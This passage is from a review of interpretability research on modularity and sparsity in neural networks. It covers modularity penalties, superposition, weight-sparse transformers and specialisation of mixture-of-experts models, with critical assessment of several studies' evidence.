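They then tested what the modules did by setting every weight in a module to −50, which effectively disabled it. In one key-finding network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

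Reversing the signs of a module's weights hurt performance more than disabling the module, because the agent then moved the wrong way. For up and down moves in the first network, the ratio of successes to failures fell from 37:1 to 9:1 when the module was disabled and to 1:103 when its signs were reversed. These interventions confirm the labels, but the wiring already made the effect of disabling the module likely. If a module supplies most of the input to the "up" and "down" outputs, disabling it will suppress those moves whatever it calculates.

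Modularity also came with worse performance. When modules first appeared, the agent's average reward was 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the two obstacle tasks, but only 0.8% lower in the key task. The networks at this stage were also much sparser, with about 90% fewer parameters than ordinary ones.

The most practical benefit came from a network that did not divide into separate modules. Soligo and colleagues used the same penalty to train an agent to play the video game Pong, and it learned a single sparse module. This sparsity was enough to reveal that the agent relied heavily on its opponent's position, so a change in the opponent's strategy could defeat it. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent, with only a small loss in performance.

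### Smaller circuits, but no extra specialisation

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a more direct penalty. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into groups before training and calculated

C = Σ_same w²/Σ_all w²

The numerator sums only the weights that join neurons in the same module. C is 1 if no weights cross between modules, and about 1/k if the weights are spread evenly over k equal modules. The training loss included a term that rewarded a high C. In the language model Pythia-70M with four modules, C rose from 0.24, no better than chance, to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

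They then trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 and measured the circuit for each class by repeatedly pruning connections that did not contribute. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the modular network.

Golechha and colleagues argue that the penalty did not produce this result simply by removing weights. They count 1,024 connections between modules, or less than 0.4% of the network's 271,424 parameters. Four equal modules in a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs should have 3,072 connections between them, not 1,024, but that is still only about 1.1% of the parameters. The likely reason for the result is that most of the network's parameters lie just before the modular part, so if a class needs only one module, the pruning can also remove the many weights that feed the others.

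The circuits were smaller, but the modules were not more specialised. Some modules were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a particular class, such as trucks, but the same was true of arbitrary groups of neurons in the ordinary network. When the researchers used the penalty to fine-tune the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, its modules did not specialise in categories of question, and it performed worse than the version without the penalty.

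Their results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. They kept one of four modules active at a time and checked whether the model still predicted correctly. In one passage, they report that only one or two modules could handle most examples alone, but in an appendix, they interpret the same measurements as showing that three of the four could each handle many of them. In another experiment, no single module was enough for 80% of examples. These accounts conflict, so the study does not establish that GPT-2 came to rely on one module.

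The effect on accuracy also varies between studies. Golechha and colleagues report no overall loss in most of their tests. When Rossigneux and Haroun applied the same penalty to two image datasets, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.7% on ImageNet-100 and rose from 47.8% to 49.0% on CIFAR-100, although the rise is within the variation between runs.

### Superposition

A network can represent more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition and demonstrates it in small ReLU networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the basic model, which compresses a list of features f into a shorter list of activations x and then tries to recover the features:

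x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the difference between f and f′, and differences in important features count more.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. Each feature can have its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). With b set to zero, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the features exactly.

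If the first two features are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still identifies the right features, but at half their true strength. Superposition causes this interference, so it works best when features rarely occur together.

Superposition makes it harder to find modules by grouping neurons. In this example, the first neuron contributes to all three features and the second to two of them, so the neurons cannot be split into a separate group for each feature. Rotating the axes does not help either, because two axes cannot line up with the three feature directions.

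Rotating the axes helps when the only problem is that features don't line up with individual neurons. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons contribute to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Saha and colleagues found modules in their recurrent networks using perpendicular directions, which correspond to such a rotation. A study can therefore miss modules either because it uses the wrong axes or because the features don't fit on any set of perpendicular axes.

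The second problem could be severe in large models. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) reports that these models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, so giving each feature its own neuron would require much larger models. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes more cautious claims about how far its results apply outside toy networks.

Modules and superposition can also coexist. For example, four neurons could represent six features if they were split into two separate pairs, with each pair representing three features. The two pairs would be perfect modules, but every neuron would still be polysemantic.

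Golechha and colleagues argue that modularity limits superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into n neurons grows roughly like e^(cn), where c depends on the allowed overlap. Splitting the neurons into k equal modules reduces this to about k·e^(cn/k) directions if every feature stays inside one module. With 100 neurons, four modules and c = 0.1, the number falls from about 22,000 to about 49. This gives researchers fewer possible features to search through. But if a task requires more features than that, the network must either lose accuracy or have more interference between features, so the features inside a module may not be easier to interpret.

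### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reduce superposition by leaving each neuron with only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

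They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss. The circuits could still do the tasks when activations outside them were replaced with their averages (mean ablation), and removing the circuits severely damaged performance.

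The researchers also spent about a day on each of three circuits that looked simple, trying to explain every step. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text. A high enough average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues realised that a longer list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. It did fail, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than its size is, because they predicted the failure before seeing it.

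*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models, far larger than in dense models, have explanations that pass two kinds of check. It also warns that the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. In complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Making a model sparser improved its interpretability but reduced its ability, while making it larger improved the trade-off between the two.

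### Experts that specialise

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another way. They replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Most large language models now use this design because it saves computation. The experts are already separate groups of neurons, so researchers do not need a clustering method to find them.

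In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from the activations of one or a few neurons. Across 12 models, classifiers given only one neuron usually did much better with neurons from experts than with those from dense models. The mixture-of-experts model OLMoE outperformed a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

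The design of the comparison somewhat favours the experts. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also reported the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to succeed. However, these models' advantage grew as the share of active experts fell, which suggests that the router's selectivity matters.

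They then asked a language model to describe each of several hundred experts from 20 passages of text in which the expert was especially active. In a separate call, a language model used the description to judge whether the expert was active in each of 20 passages, ten that activated it and ten that did not. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. A perfect score is 1, but answering "yes" for all 20 passages would already give 0.67.

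The descriptions also helped predict the experts' behaviour. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues used the descriptions to write new sentences that should activate the expert and lead it to promote a particular word. In "the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should respond to "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the word. Since OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, a random expert would be active about one time in eight.

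Most of these experts did narrow jobs, such as completing the names of chemicals or closing brackets in mathematical documents, and few covered a broad subject such as biology. This helps explain why it is hard to use only part of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model for one subject, since processing a text about biology also requires experts for grammar and punctuation.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training so that experts would specialise by topic without anyone having to label the documents. Their model and the ordinary model they compared it with both have 128 experts and use eight for each token. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts, and the size of the pool varies from one document to the next. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that are often used together come to handle the same subjects.

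To see what the models had learned, the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they used and asked an AI system to describe each group. The ordinary model's groups had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "proper names". EMO's included health, US politics and reviews of films and books.

EMO's experts were also easier to use separately. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in EMO and 10 in the ordinary model. With an eighth of the experts, it fell by about 3 points in EMO and 15 in the ordinary model. This is good evidence of functional modularity. With all its experts, EMO performed nearly as well overall as the ordinary model, scoring slightly better on one of five sets of benchmarks and 0.8 to 1.9 points worse on the others.

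### Modularity with sparsity held fixed

Many attempts to make networks more modular also make them sparser, so it is hard to tell which change makes them easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues varied sparsity but did not measure modularity. Soligo and colleagues changed both. Their networks became less modular when they removed distance as a factor in their penalty, but they did not compare how well people could understand the two versions.

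Golechha and colleagues ran the closest test that uses circuit size as the measure, since their penalty applied to only about 1% of the CNN's weights. Their results suggest that modularity can shrink circuits without making the whole network much sparser. But they tested only one small network and did not match the number of non-zero weights exactly.

EMO comes closer to holding sparsity fixed, because both models have the same design, number of experts and number of active experts per token, and differ only in their training objective. But the results are weak evidence about which model is easier to understand. "Prepositions" is as clear a description as "health", so EMO changed what the groups of experts do but didn't necessarily make them easier to describe. Part of the result also follows directly from the training rule, which forces tokens from the same document to share experts.

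A better test would be to train networks with the same number of non-zero weights in every layer and penalise connections between modules in only some of the networks. Researchers could then compare the size of the circuits and how well people predict the effects of interventions.

Even a careful researcher could test for the wrong kind of module. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that modules in ordinary networks are hard to find partly because it is unclear what form they would take. It proposes studying mixture-of-experts models first, because their division into experts is known.

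### Separable but opaque, readable but entangled

A module can be easy to isolate and still hard to understand. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Training removed nearly all the connections between its modules without harming its performance. The network still appeared to use the same method as ordinary networks, which represent the numbers with sine and cosine waves. The researchers recognised this method because others had already worked it out in a network without such modules. Dividing a network into modules may shorten the search for a circuit, but it does not explain why the network would use waves to add.

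The same applies to an expert that closes brackets. Researchers can learn from its label when it is active and what it promotes, but they would still have to study its neurons to find out how it chooses the right bracket.

Groups of neurons can also be easy to label but unable to work alone. In Rossigneux and Haroun's networks of competing groups, images from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, tended to activate the same group most strongly, even when all the groups stayed on during training. But networks trained this way performed poorly when the researchers then kept only the strongest group on. A group could work alone only if the others had also been switched off during training.

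Information can also be readable without being confined to one module. In Béna and Goodman's networks, both digits could often be read from the activity of either module.

Well-understood circuits may not look like modules in a network's wiring. The parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the sparse model, while a simplified version of the circuit needs only four connections. A method that looks for densely connected groups would be unlikely to group these parts together. Gao and colleagues found them by starting from a task and removing everything the task did not require.
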